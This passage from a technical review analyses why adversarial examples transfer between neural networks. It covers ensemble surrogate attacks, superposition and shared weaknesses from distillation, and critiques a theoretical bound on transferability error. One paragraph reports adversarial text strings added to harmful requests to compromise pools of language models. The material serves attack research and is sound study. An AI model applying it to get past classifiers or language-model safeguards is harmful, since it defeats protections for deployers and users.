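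Both sides therefore agree that flaws peculiar to one model do not transfer. An ensemble attack should average such flaws away.

### The same image, different mistakes

When an adversarial example transfers, the two models may still make different mistakes. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues separated cases where the target gave the same wrong label as the surrogate from cases where it gave a different one, in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2021). The same mistake was common, and more so between models with more transfer overall. But different mistakes occurred even between very similar models, and larger perturbations did not remove them.

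A single perturbation may contain fragile patterns for several labels, and different models may weigh those patterns differently. Researchers tested this by perturbing images to make one model predict one random label and a second model predict another, which worked on more than 90% of CIFAR-10 images. They then made two training sets from the same perturbed images, one with the labels chosen for the first model (a ResNet-18) and one with the labels chosen for the second (a VGG-16). A new VGG-16 reached 53.9% accuracy on ordinary images after training on the first set and 71.0% after training on the second, so the perturbed images did contain usable patterns for both labels.

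A new ResNet-18 reached 51.3% accuracy with the first set but only 10.2% with the second. With ten labels, 10.2% is about what chance would give, although Waseda and colleagues count it as better than chance. ResNet-18 may be unable to learn some of the patterns that VGG-16 uses, or that training run may have failed. On another dataset, STL-10, a ResNet-18 reached 53.7% in the equivalent test. Even two models with the same architecture and initial weights came to use fragile patterns differently, apparently because of randomness in training, such as the order of the images.

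This matters most for targeted attacks, which succeed only if the perturbation makes the target model output the same wrong class as the surrogates. Waseda and colleagues tested targeted attacks against VGG-16 on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, comparing ResNet-18 as the only surrogate with ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 together.

| Outcome | ResNet-18 alone | With DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 not fooled | 414 | 1,988 |
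| Only ResNet-18 fooled | 3,910 | 1,954 |
| Both fooled, different wrong labels | 250 | 216 |
| Both fooled, same wrong label | 426 | 842 |

Adding the second surrogate nearly doubled the number of shared mistakes, but it also made the attack fail almost five times as often on ResNet-18. Waseda and colleagues take this to mean that the ensemble attack stops exploiting patterns that only ResNet-18 uses.

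They also cite the fall in different mistakes, from 250 to 216, but this is weaker evidence. Among images that fooled ResNet-18, the share that VGG-16 got wrong in a different way rose slightly, from 5.5% to 7.2%, while the share it got wrong in the same way rose from 9% to 28%. Adding a surrogate therefore mainly made the models share more mistakes, rather than make fewer different ones. This fits the large gains from ensembles in targeted attacks.

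### Features packed into overlapping directions

Another explanation concerns how a network represents features internally. A layer represents an image as a list of numbers, and researchers often treat each feature the network has learned as a direction in the space of such lists. A layer with 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but it can hold many more features if their directions overlap a little, which is known as superposition.

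The overlap usually does little harm because an ordinary image activates few features at once, but an attacker can activate many. If 200 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05, raising each of them by 0.1 raises the reading of the target feature by 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1. The network then responds as though the target feature were present.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and vulnerability in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the data increased both superposition and the damage an attack could do, except for a dip where the features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced both. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports a correlation of about 0.99 between their measure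 of superposition and vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis could measure superposition only indirectly in ResNet-18, but the adversarially trained versions appeared to have less of it there too. These experiments did not test whether attacks transfer between models.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, did measure transfer, in an artificial task. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. A linear network has to squeeze the evidence into fewer numbers than there are classes. Let vᵢ be the direction in which the network stores input i, and w_c the direction along which it reads the score for class c. The best perturbation for moving an input from class j to class k then changes input i in proportion to

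vᵢ · (w_k − w_j).

This expression depends only on the overlaps between directions. Rotating all the directions together keeps the overlaps and the best attack the same, but rearranging the directions relative to each other changes them. For example, suppose two networks store three classes in two dimensions and read each class along the direction in which they store it. Both place class 1 at (1, 0) and class 2 at (0, 1), but one places class 3 at (0.71, 0.71) and the other at (0.71, −0.71). To turn class 1 into class 2, the best attack on the first network changes the three inputs in the proportions (−1, 1, 0), and the best attack on the second changes them in the proportions (−1, 1, −1.41). The cosine between the two attacks is 0.71.

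Stevinson and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starts on each of three kinds of data. They compared how the networks arranged the classes and how often attacks transferred from one network to another.

| Which classes tend to appear together | Similarity of arrangement (six classes, two dimensions) | Transfer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None, all independent | 0.18 | 5 |
| Fixed pairs | 0.47 | 33 |
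| Neighbours around a ring | 0.92 | 98 |

The networks share an architecture and are more than 95% accurate, but the transfer of adversarial examples between them ranges from almost none to almost complete. How much transfers depends on correlations in the data. Networks tend to arrange features that often occur together so that they interfere less, and strong correlations leave fewer arrangements that achieve this. When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

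The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers. When an attack switched an image from one label to another, they measured how the scores of the remaining labels changed and compared those changes with the overlaps between label directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer held two numbers and 0.16 when it held ten. Networks trained from different starting points also developed similar overlaps. According to the review, this analysis covers only the output layer, not features recovered from inside the network.

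One result suggests that this kind of sharing depends on the models making errors. When the researchers started from a transformer pretrained on ImageNet, it classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, and the arrangement of labels varied at random from run to run. They suggest that networks trained only on CIFAR-10 arrange labels alike because they confuse the same pairs, such as cats and dogs. They present superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause of adversarial examples.

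Like Ilyas and colleagues, Stevinson and colleagues trace shared weaknesses to the data, but the two groups differ on what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues hold that the feature itself is easy to reverse, while Stevinson and colleagues hold that fragility depends on how a network stores the feature. In their account, the same feature could be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the directions that matter for the decision.

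### Weaknesses inherited from a shared teacher

Models can also become alike after their initial training. In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) asked whether students of one teacher acquire common weaknesses. Their score is the smallest number of different perturbations of an input that together fool a given share of a pool of models, divided by the size of the pool. For fooling 17 models in a pool of 20, the score is 0.05 if one perturbation fools all 17 and 0.85 if each model needs its own. A low score means that the models share weaknesses. To estimate it, the researchers attack the whole pool as an ensemble, set aside the models that were fooled, and attack the rest.

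The first experiment compared three pools of MNIST classifiers. One pool varied only the random starting weights, a second also varied the training data and training method, and a third added different architectures. With a small budget, the third pool needed far more perturbations than the other two. Its models may have been harder to fool individually, since a model that no attack can fool also raises the score.

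The distillation experiment largely avoids this problem. The researchers trained 20 models from the varied pool on 240,000 digit images labelled by a single ResNet-18. The success rate against individual models barely changed, but fooling 85% of the pool took substantially fewer perturbations, so the models had come to share more weaknesses. Some of this increase could come from training on the same images rather than from the ResNet-18's labels.

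They found a similar trend in language models, where the attacks were strings of text added to harmful requests. After the models were trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the average number of attacks needed to compromise every model fell from 5.4 to 4.1 in a pool of eight, and from 3.3 to 3.1 in a pool of six. Further training on outputs of Claude Opus 4.6 lowered these averages to 3.8 and 1.7. For a separate pool of ten small models, the pool's score fell by 15.0% and individual robustness fell by 5.3%, so part of the change in language models may reflect weaker individual models.

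### What to expect from one more surrogate

The table shows the different implications of these explanations for an attacker choosing another surrogate. The researchers did not test most of these implications directly. The table omits Gorton and Lewis because their experiments concern the vulnerability of single models.

| Source | Same data and architecture | Other data | Another architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
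| Ilyas and colleagues | Helps a little, by averaging out chance differences in the features learned | Helps if the data contain the same fragile patterns | Helps if it can learn the patterns that the target uses |
| Nakkiran | Filters out flaws of a single training run | Also filters out flaws caused by particular training images | Also filters out flaws of one design |
| Waseda and colleagues | Helps, since even near-identical models use patterns differently | Should help if the models still agree on some patterns | Helps targeted attacks in particular |
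| Stevinson and colleagues | Adds little if the data already force one arrangement | Helps only if features occur together as in the target's data | Adds little if the arrangement stays the same |
| Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues | Adds little, since the models already share most weaknesses | Adds little unless the weaknesses differ; a surrogate with the target's teacher should help most | Brings in weaknesses that the other surrogates lack |

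The clearest disagreement is over whether architecture matters as well as data. The results of Waseda and colleagues suggest that it does, as does He and colleagues' finding that adversarial examples made on copies of ResNet-18 transfer less well to other architectures. If data alone determined the shared weaknesses, adding a surrogate with a new architecture would improve transfer little more than adding another copy of an existing one.

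The effect of different training data is harder to judge, because most large ensembles tested so far consist of ImageNet classifiers, which differ in architecture but share the same data. The 2024 attack on GPT-4o used surrogates that were trained on pictures with captions instead of ImageNet labels. Its success suggests that models can share weaknesses without training on the same labelled dataset, although GPT-4o may have learned from many of the same pictures as the surrogates.

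## Is attacking more models like training on more data?

A model trained on only a few examples often does well on those examples and badly on new ones. Similarly, an adversarial example built on one surrogate often fools that surrogate but few other models. In this analogy, the surrogates are the training data, and the adversarial example takes the place of the model. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the comparison to Dong and colleagues (2018), who introduced MI-FGSM.

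| Training a model | Building an adversarial example |
|---|---|
| Adjust the weights | Adjust the pixel values |
| Training examples | Surrogate models |
| New examples | Target models |
| Average loss on the training examples | Average loss on the surrogates |
| Overfitting to the training examples | Fooling the surrogates but not the targets |

Before anyone had a theory of the analogy, attackers used it to borrow methods that improve training, such as momentum. Lin and colleagues (2019) added Nesterov acceleration, a refinement of momentum, and also attacked scaled copies of the image, much as people enlarge a dataset with altered copies of its images. In this analogy, attacking an ensemble would correspond to collecting more data.

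Some of the results described above look like reduced overfitting. When Waseda and colleagues added a second surrogate, their attack fooled the first one less often, but the target more often made the same mistakes as the first. Similarly, a model trained on more data often fits each example less closely but does better on new ones.

The quantities are very different, though. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels gives the attacker 150,528 values to adjust, while a typical ensemble has about four surrogates. Four surrogates still more than doubled the success rate on the transformers in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, although from those numbers alone we would expect severe overfitting.

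### Transferability error

Yao and colleagues turn the analogy into a theory. They assume that the surrogates and the target come from the same distribution of models; a target from a different distribution needs separate treatment. The population risk L_P(z) of an adversarial example z is its average loss over the whole distribution, and the empirical risk L_E(z) is its average loss over the N surrogates. The attacker wants the risk to be high because it measures the models' loss. If the loss is 1 when the example fools a model and 0 when it does not, the population risk is the share of models in the distribution that the example fools.

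Let z* be the input with the highest population risk within the perturbation budget, and let z be the one with the highest empirical risk, which is what an ensemble attack looks for. The transferability error is

TE = L_P(z*) − L_P(z).

Transferability error measures how far an attack falls short of the best possible one, so it is never negative. An attack can have a low error and still rarely succeed. If the best perturbation within the budget fools only 5% of models, an attack that fools 4% has an error of 0.01.

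Let G be the largest gap between the two risks, in either direction, over all inputs. The transferability error is at most 2G, for the following reasons:

1. Since z has the highest empirical risk, L_E(z) − L_E(z*) is zero or more. Adding it to the error cannot make the total smaller, so TE ≤ L_P(z*) − L_P(z) + L_E(z) − L_E(z*).
2. Rearranging the right-hand side gives [L_P(z*) − L_E(z*)] + [L_E(z) − L_P(z)].
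3. Each bracket is the gap between the two risks at a single input, so neither can exceed G.

Suppose an attacker has two perturbations to choose from. One fools 60% of all models but only 50% of the surrogates, and the other fools 45% of all models but 55% of the surrogates. The attacker chooses the second, so the transferability error is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15. Both gaps are 0.10, so the limit is 0.20.

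The proof assumes that the attack finds the input with the highest empirical risk. If it falls short by τ, the limit becomes 2G + τ. This matters for large ensembles because the cancelling gradients that Liu and colleagues found with plain MI-FGSM in 2024 can stall the attack. Extra surrogates can therefore bring the two risks closer while making the empirical risk harder to maximise.

### How freely an input can divide the surrogates

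If the input is fixed before the surrogates are drawn, the empirical risk is an ordinary sample average. An example that fools half of all models will fool, on average, half of four independently drawn surrogates, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. With 64 surrogates, the standard deviation falls to about six points. But the attacker chooses the input after seeing the surrogates, and may pick one that does unusually well on them by luck. The theory therefore has to bound the gap between the empirical risk and the risk over all models for every input at once.

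To do this, Yao and colleagues define an ensemble version of Rademacher complexity, a standard quantity in learning theory. Toss a coin for each surrogate, and let σᵢ be +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Then find the input that makes

(1/N) × [σ₁ℓ₁ + σ₂ℓ₂ + … + σ_Nℓ_N]

as large as possible, where ℓᵢ is the loss of surrogate i. The complexity R_N is the average of this maximum over all coin tosses. It is large if, for almost any division of the surrogates, some input fools the "heads" and leaves the "tails" unharmed. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, R_N cannot exceed 1/2. The original version measures how well a class of models can fit random labels.

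Real inputs can divide even very similar models, as Nakkiran's non-transferring adversarial examples did with copies of ResNet-18.

Linear models show why the complexity falls as surrogates are added. Suppose model i multiplies the pixel values x by its weights wᵢ and adds up the results. Let the input have length at most B and each set of weights have length at most C. The input that best separates heads from tails points along the sum of the σᵢwᵢ, and it reaches B/N times the length of that sum. Because the signs are random, the cross terms cancel on average, and the average squared length of the sum is at most NC². This gives

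R_N ≤ BC/√N.

A linear model's input gradient is its weight vector, so this is the same cancellation that removed model-specific noise in the geometric account.

For networks with l layers, and a loss that changes no faster than the network's output, Yao and colleagues prove that

R_N ≤ (√(2l ln 2) + 1) × BT/√N.

T is the product of each layer's largest weight norm among the surrogates, and it grows quickly with depth. With three layers of norm 5 and inputs of length 10, the limit on R_N is about 3,800/√N. Since R_N cannot exceed 1/2 anyway, this limit is informative only above about 58 million surrogates.

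### The full bound

Yao and colleagues' main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

TE ≤ 4R_N + √[(18γβ²/N) × ln(2^(2+1/γ) × H^(1/α) / δ)].

Here β is the largest possible loss, α is any number above 1, and γ = α/(α − 1). The Hellinger integral H accounts for dependence between the surrogates by comparing their joint distribution with the product of their individual distributions. It equals 1 if the surrogates are independent and is larger otherwise.

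The Hellinger term comes from Esposito and Mondelli (2023), in *Concentration without Independence via Information Measures*, whose method is to pretend that the variables are independent and then pay a price for the pretence. With α = 2, the true probability of any event is at most

√(its probability under independence × H).

Suppose a guarantee fails once in 10,000 draws when the surrogates are independent. If H = 4, it fails in at most 2% of draws when they are dependent. But the logarithm of H can grow in proportion to the number of variables, and then Esposito and Mondelli's inequality cannot rule out errors below a certain size, however many variables there are.

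### The bound in numbers

Take the most favourable assumption, that the surrogates are independent. With a loss of at most 1, 95% confidence and α = 2, the square root in the theorem simplifies to

√[(36/N) × ln(4√2/0.05)] ≈ √(170.2/N).

| Surrogates | Square-root term |
|---|---|
| 4 | 6.5 |
| 18 | 3.1 |
| 64 | 1.6 |
| 171 | just under 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 |
| 17,000 | 0.10 |

The transferability error cannot exceed 1 here, so the theorem guarantees nothing for fewer than 171 surrogates. The complexity term loosens the bound further, adding at least 0.75 with four surrogates if some input fools all four and another fools none.

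The bound is loose partly because the proof adds up six copies of the same fluctuation, and partly because it sets α = 2, which adds a penalty for dependence even when there is none. Letting α go to infinity lowers the threshold from 171 surrogates to 92. The proof also takes the largest gap over all inputs instead of only those within the perturbation budget, so the guarantee is the same for small perturbations as for large ones. The bound also doesn't improve when the models are alike. If every model in the distribution were identical, one surrogate would be enough, but the bound would still require many.

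The theorem does show that the transferability error goes to zero as the ensemble grows, if the surrogates are independent and the complexity keeps falling. It does not explain why four surrogates beat one, because it is consistent with any result for either number. It also cannot be used to rank two ensembles, since a lower upper bound does not imply a lower error. Yao and colleagues similarly note that loosening an earlier upper bound on transfer need not change the quantity it limits.

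A direct test gives a much stronger guarantee. If an attacker tries a finished adversarial example on 64 new models drawn independently from the same distribution, Hoeffding's inequality implies, with 95% confidence, that the share of those models it fools is within 17 percentage points of the share it would fool across the whole distribution.

Yao and colleagues also derive a bound based on the mutual information I, which measures how much the adversarial example depends on the particular surrogates used. As α again grows without limit, the average gap between the two risks is at most √(I/(2N)) for independent surrogates and a loss of at most 1. If the attacker chooses from 1,000 perturbations fixed in advance, I is at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9. The average gap is then at most 0.93 with four surrogates and 0.23 with 64. The bound is therefore informative at realistic ensemble sizes in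 this example, but a gradient attack chooses from far more than 1,000 perturbations.

For dependent surrogates, their version adds a penalty that does not shrink with N. This penalty is unnecessary because it bounds a difference that is always zero. The average loss is the same under the actual joint distribution as under independence, since it depends only on how each model behaves individually.

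### Does the proof need independent surrogates?

Yao and colleagues say their theorem differs from ordinary learning theory mainly in how it treats dependence, but one step of the published proof still requires independence.

The step, known as symmetrisation, links R_N to the gap between the risks. The proof introduces a second set of N surrogates, drawn in the same way as the first. The average empirical risk over such sets equals the population risk, so the proof can compare the first set with the second instead of with the whole distribution. It then swaps the two models in each position with probability 1/2, and these swaps produce the random signs in R_N. The argument works only if swapping some of the models leaves the probabilities unchanged.

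The symmetrisation step holds for independent surrogates but can fail for dependent ones. Suppose half of all models are type A and half are type B, and an attacker's four surrogates are always the same type. One input fools only type A models and another fools only type B models, so each fools half of all models. Whichever type the surrogates are, one of the inputs fools none of them, so its population risk exceeds its empirical risk by 0.5. If the step held, the largest such excess would average at most 2R_N, which is 0.375 here. The step fails because swapping one model between AAAA and BBBB produces BAAA, a set that never occurs.

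The theorem still holds because the two mistakes in its published proof cancel out. Esposito and Mondelli's inequality measures deviations from the average under independence, but Yao and colleagues apply it to deviations from the average under the actual joint distribution. If the proof uses the average under independence throughout, every swap is between independent models and the step is valid. The Hellinger term then accounts for the difference, and the final formula stays the same.

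Dependence between models can still add a large term. In a simplified example, Yao and colleagues give each model t possible settings of its weights and treat f of the N models as fixed rather than free to vary. This adds 18 × ln t × f/N inside the square root. For a network with a million 32-bit weights, ln t is about 22 million, so even with one fixed model, it would take about 400 million surrogates to bring the added term below 1. Yao and colleagues note that the true Hellinger term may be smaller than their estimate, and that the added term vanishes in large ensembles only if f grows more slowly than N.

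### Dependence is not the same as similarity

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat diverse surrogates in an ensemble attack as the counterpart of independent data in learning theory in their conference slides, and their paper recommends diverse surrogates to reduce the Hellinger term. But models can be similar without being statistically dependent. Networks trained on the same dataset from separate random initializations may behave almost identically, yet they are independent draws from the distribution of networks trained that way, so H = 1.

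The Hellinger term can also be the same for good and bad choices of surrogates. Suppose an attacker uses two surrogates, each of type A or B. For α = 2, H = 2 whether the two are always the same type or always one of each. A matched pair gives a badly misleading empirical risk for the two inputs above, while a mixed pair gives exactly the population risk. The Hellinger term therefore cannot justify choosing diverse surrogates.

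Some evidence suggests that redundant surrogates add little. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* tests an attack called CSA, which uses several checkpoints of each surrogate, saved at different stages of training. The attack became more successful as the number of surrogates increased from 4 to 6 to 8, even though the total number of checkpoints stayed at 28. Several checkpoints of one network therefore seem to help less than the same number of different networks, though the added networks may also have resembled some of the targets more closely.

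### Do simpler surrogates help?

The limit on R_N rises with the size of the surrogates' weights, so Yao and colleagues recommend simpler surrogates when an attack overfits. The analogy with training is weaker here. In ordinary training, a simpler model is less able to overfit. In an attack, the adversarial example takes the model's place, so the closest equivalent to a simpler model would be a smaller perturbation budget. Simplifying the surrogates is more like changing the data. It also makes the surrogates less like the targets, although the theorem assumes that surrogates and targets come from the same distribution.

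In one experiment, Yao and colleagues capped the length of each weight vector in networks with one to three fully connected or convolutional layers. The table shows classification accuracy under attack, averaged over the three depths. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Cap on weights | Fully connected (%) | Convolutional (%) | All six (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86.0 | 98.2 | 92.1 |
| 0.5 | 67.2 | 97.5 | 82.4 |
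| 1.0 | 58.9 | 96.8 | 77.9 |
| 2.0 | 61.1 | 96.8 | 78.9 |
| 4.0 | 61.4 | 96.8 | 79.1 |
| 5.0 | 62.8 | 98.1 | 80.5 |

They interpret this as a trade-off in which moderate caps work best. But most of the change comes from making the networks less simple. Raising the cap from 0.1 to 1.0 lowers average accuracy by 14 points, and raising it further to 5.0 increases accuracy by only 2.6 points. The cap barely affects the convolutional networks. A tight cap could still reduce the transferability error if it also reduced the success of the best possible attack, but the experiment does not measure the two separately.

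Yao and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs with 100 labels. Attacks succeeded more often when they trained the surrogates with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. A weaker penalty allows more complex surrogates, and they attribute this result to the surrogates being stronger models.

A test on ImageNet supports their recommendation better. They fine-tuned VGG-16, Inception-v3 and Visformer with a sparse softmax loss, which encourages a model to give most labels zero probability. The overall size of the weights fell by 11% in VGG-16, 21% in Visformer and 1% in Inception-v3. They ran three ensemble attacks on the original and fine-tuned surrogates: MI-FGSM, SVRE (which reduces the variance of the gradients) and SIA (which transforms the image during the attack). The table gives success rates in percent on the five targets that were not surrogates,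 before and after fine-tuning.

| Target | MI-FGSM | SVRE | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.0 → 68.9 | 65.2 → 66.9 | 97.2 → 98.1 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 76.8 → 79.2 | 79.0 → 81.2 | 98.4 → 98.2 |
| ViT | 37.3 → 39.0 | 32.4 → 34.2 | 75.9 → 79.2 |
| PiT | 53.8 → 54.5 | 49.2 → 51.3 | 91.9 → 93.2 |
| Swin | 66.7 → 68.1 | 64.3 → 65.9 | 96.1 → 97.5 |

Success rose in 14 of the 15 comparisons, by an average of 1.3 to 1.9 points depending on the attack. Lower complexity may not be the cause of this small improvement, because the new loss also changed the shape of the models' outputs, and the fine-tuned surrogates had more training than the originals. A fairer baseline would be the same networks fine-tuned for just as long with the ordinary loss.

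### How success grows with the number of surrogates

Yao and colleagues also built larger ensembles, using up to 18 of 54 small networks, to attack a ResNet-18 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Success rose with the number of surrogates on all three datasets. But they added the fully connected networks before the convolutional ones. Since the target was also convolutional, some of the later gains may have come from adding surrogates more like the target rather than from having more surrogates.

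The theoretical rates do not match the steady growth in success rate that Liu and colleagues measured in 2024 with up to 64 surrogates. For independent surrogates, they prove that the distance between the adversarial example and the best possible one shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, as Yao and colleagues' bound does, and that the resulting error in the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The error shrinks faster because the loss is level at its peak, so a small distance from the peak lowers the loss roughly in proportion to the square of that distance. Under a 1/√N rule, going from 32 to 64 surrogates should reduce the error by only 18% as much as going from 1 to 2, and under a 1/N rule by only 3% as much. The measured gain per doubling did not shrink. The theory and the measurements don't strictly conflict, because success rate is different from loss and Yao and colleagues' result is only an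 upper limit. The 1/N result also applies only to very large ensembles. For cross-entropy loss, its formula gives an error of about D/(2N), where D is the number of pixel values. That is roughly 1,200 for a 224 × 224 colour image and 64 surrogates, whereas the measured losses ranged from about 0 to 10. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their ImageNet models are not independent draws, and treat the theorem as a sign that the attack converges, not as an explanation of the measured curve. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* later compared 4, 6 and 8 surrogates, but this range is too narrow to show which rule is right.

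## What does the split into vulnerability and diversity explain?

Besides their upper bound, Yao and colleagues prove an exact equation that splits the transferability error into vulnerability and diversity. From this they conclude that an attacker should choose surrogates that are both strong and diverse.

### Deriving the split

The equation applies to squared loss in a task with two labels, y = 1 and y = −1. Each model outputs a number f, whose sign is the predicted label, and its loss is (f − y)². For any adversarial example z, m is the average output over all the models that z might be used to attack.

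1. For each model, write f − y as (f − m) + (m − y).
2. Square it to get (f − m)² + (m − y)² + 2(f − m)(m − y).
3. Average over the models. The first term becomes the variance of the outputs, and the second is the same for every model. The third vanishes, because f − m averages to zero and m − y does not vary.

The population risk is therefore

L_P(z) = (m − y)² + Var(f),

and the transferability error is

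TE = L_P(z*) − (m − y)² − Var(f).

Here (m − y)², the loss of the average prediction, is the vulnerability, and Var(f) is the diversity. Suppose the true label is 1, and half the models output 0 while the other half output −1. The average output is −0.5, so the vulnerability is (−0.5 − 1)² = 2.25. The variance is 0.25. Their sum is 2.5, which equals the average of the two losses, 1 and 4.

The remaining term, L_P(z*), depends only on the distribution of models, the perturbation budget and the loss, so the attacker can reduce the error only by raising L_P(z). The equation splits the population risk into vulnerability and diversity, but it does not determine how high that risk could go.

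Statisticians call this result the bias–variance decomposition. Someone training a model wants both terms to be small, while an attacker wants their sum to be large. Yao and colleagues prove a similar split for the loss on the surrogates when it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

### What the equation leaves out

The proof never uses the fact that z is adversarial, so the equation also holds for an unaltered photograph, random noise, or an example built on a single surrogate. The number of surrogates does not appear in the equation, so the equation is consistent with transfer that improves, stays the same, or gets worse as the ensemble grows.

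The variance is also taken over the models the example might be used against, which the attacker does not choose. The attacker's choice of surrogates affects the two terms only by changing which example the attack finds. The proof does not imply that surrogates with varied outputs lead to an example on which other models' outputs vary.

A successful choice of surrogates could do the opposite. Suppose every model outputs either 1 or −1, the true label is 1, and an example fools a fraction q of the models. The average output is then 1 − 2q, so the vulnerability is 4q², the variance is 4q(1 − q), and the population risk is 4q.

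| Models fooled | Vulnerability | Variance | Population risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 75% | 2.25 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 100% | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The variance is highest when the example fools half of the models, and it is zero when the example fools all of them. So if a varied set of surrogates helps the attacker go from fooling half of the models to fooling all of them, the "diversity" term in the equation falls from its maximum to zero.

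Vulnerability and diversity trade off in the lower rows of the table because the models' outputs have limits. When all the models give the most wrong output possible, they cannot disagree. Yao and colleagues attribute the trade-off to the mathematical form of the equation, but the equation alone does not impose one, since both terms rise in the first three rows.

### Higher risk, fewer models fooled

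In the table, the population risk rises with the success rate, but only because every output is 1 or −1. With other outputs, one can rise while the other falls. The true label is again 1.

| Outputs | Vulnerability | Variance | Population risk | Models fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All −0.2 | 1.44 | 0 | 1.44 | 100% |
| Half 1, half −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 40% 1, 60% −1 | 1.44 | 0.96 | 2.40 | 60% |

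The example in the first row fools every model, while the one in the second row fools only half of them. An attacker who follows the equation would still prefer the second, because its population risk is higher, which makes its transferability error 0.56 lower.

Yao and colleagues advise that more diversity reduces the transferability error if the vulnerability stays the same. The third row has the same vulnerability as the first row and more variance, so its error is lower, but its success rate is 60% instead of 100%.

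This happens because squared loss measures how wrong a model is, while the success rate depends only on whether it is wrong. An output of −1 adds 4 to the total loss and an output of −0.2 adds 1.44, although both are mistakes. A few very wrong models can therefore add more loss than many slightly wrong ones. The mismatch gets worse if outputs can exceed 1. For example, if every model output 3, the population risk would be 4 even though every model would be right.

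Disagreement among the models helps the attacker when their average prediction is still correct. If all models output 0.2, the example fools none of them. If 60% output 1 and 40% output −1, the average is still 0.2, but the example fools 40% of them.

The general rule comes from Domingos's *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, one of the works that inspired Yao and colleagues. For a loss of 1 for each mistake and 0 for each correct answer, Domingos defines variance as the share of models whose prediction differs from the most common one. The average of this loss over models is the attack success rate. With two labels, variance adds to the error when the most common prediction is right and subtracts from it when that prediction is wrong. For example, if 30% of models differ from the majority, the attack succeeds on 30% of models when the majority is right and on 70% when it is wrong.

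With more than two labels, an untargeted attack fails only on the models that predict the correct label. Suppose the image shows a dog, and 60% of models predict "cat", 20% "fox" and 20% "dog". Although 40% of models disagree with the majority, only half of those are correct, so the attack succeeds on 80%. A targeted attack aiming for "cat" fails on all 40%.

Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, prove a related limit for the same loss. The gap between an ensemble's error rate and the average error rate of its members always depends on the true label, so no measure of disagreement that ignores the label, such as the variance that Yao and colleagues use, can give its size.

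Even the sign of the variance term depends on how the attacker writes the objective. A targeted attack on label t maximises −(f − t)², and the average of this over the models is

−(m − t)² − Var(f).

Under the targeted objective, disagreement between models lowers the attack's score. With only two labels, moving a model away from 1 and moving it towards −1 are the same goal, but the two objectives rank the examples above in opposite orders. The targeted objective gives −0.64 when all models output −0.2, and −2 when half output 1 and half output −1, so it correctly ranks the example that fools every model higher. The split would therefore imply that diversity among the targets is undesirable for targeted attacks, where ensembles have brought some of the largest gains.

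### The same split over the surrogates

An attacker cannot compute averages over models that are out of reach. In an appendix, Yao and colleagues give a second version of the equation that uses only the N surrogates:

L_E(z) = (average surrogate output − y)² + variance of the surrogates' outputs.

This is an older result from ensemble learning, the study of how to combine several models into one better predictor. Krogh and Vedelsby showed in the 1990s that, for squared loss, the loss of an ensemble's average prediction equals the average loss of its members minus their spread. Moving the spread to the other side gives the equation above. *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) explains that the result is a rearranged bias–variance decomposition, with an average over a finite set of models in place of an expectation.

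In ensemble learning, the equation supports disagreement among the members of a defence because, if their average loss stays the same, more spread lowers the ensemble's loss. It also supports disagreement among an attacker's surrogates because, if the loss of their average prediction stays the same, more spread raises their average loss. Yao and colleagues recommend diversity to both attackers and defenders, but the two recommendations hold different quantities fixed, and in practice changing the models usually alters both quantities.

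Wood and colleagues likewise advise against maximising diversity in ordinary ensembles, because diversity reduces the expected loss only if the members' own bias and variance stay the same. In one of their MNIST experiments, an ensemble of networks with 20 hidden units was much more diverse than an ensemble of networks with 100, but it performed worse because its members were weaker.

The surrogate version does help distinguish two kinds of ensemble attack. Attacks that average the surrogates' losses maximise vulnerability plus diversity, while those that average the outputs and then compute one loss maximise vulnerability alone. The same holds for cross-entropy when the attacker averages logits, because averaging logits is equivalent to taking a normalised geometric mean of the probabilities, which is the average that the split for this loss requires.

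Suppose there are two labels, and two surrogates give the true label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their average loss is 1.20. Averaging their logits gives a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. The difference, 0.51, comes entirely from their disagreement. Averaging losses therefore rewards making the surrogates disagree, unlike averaging logits. Comparing the two attacks on unseen models could test whether rewarding disagreement helps transfer.

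The surrogate version still describes only the surrogates. To apply it to the target models, the attacker needs a separate guarantee that the empirical risk is close to the population risk, and the split does not provide one.

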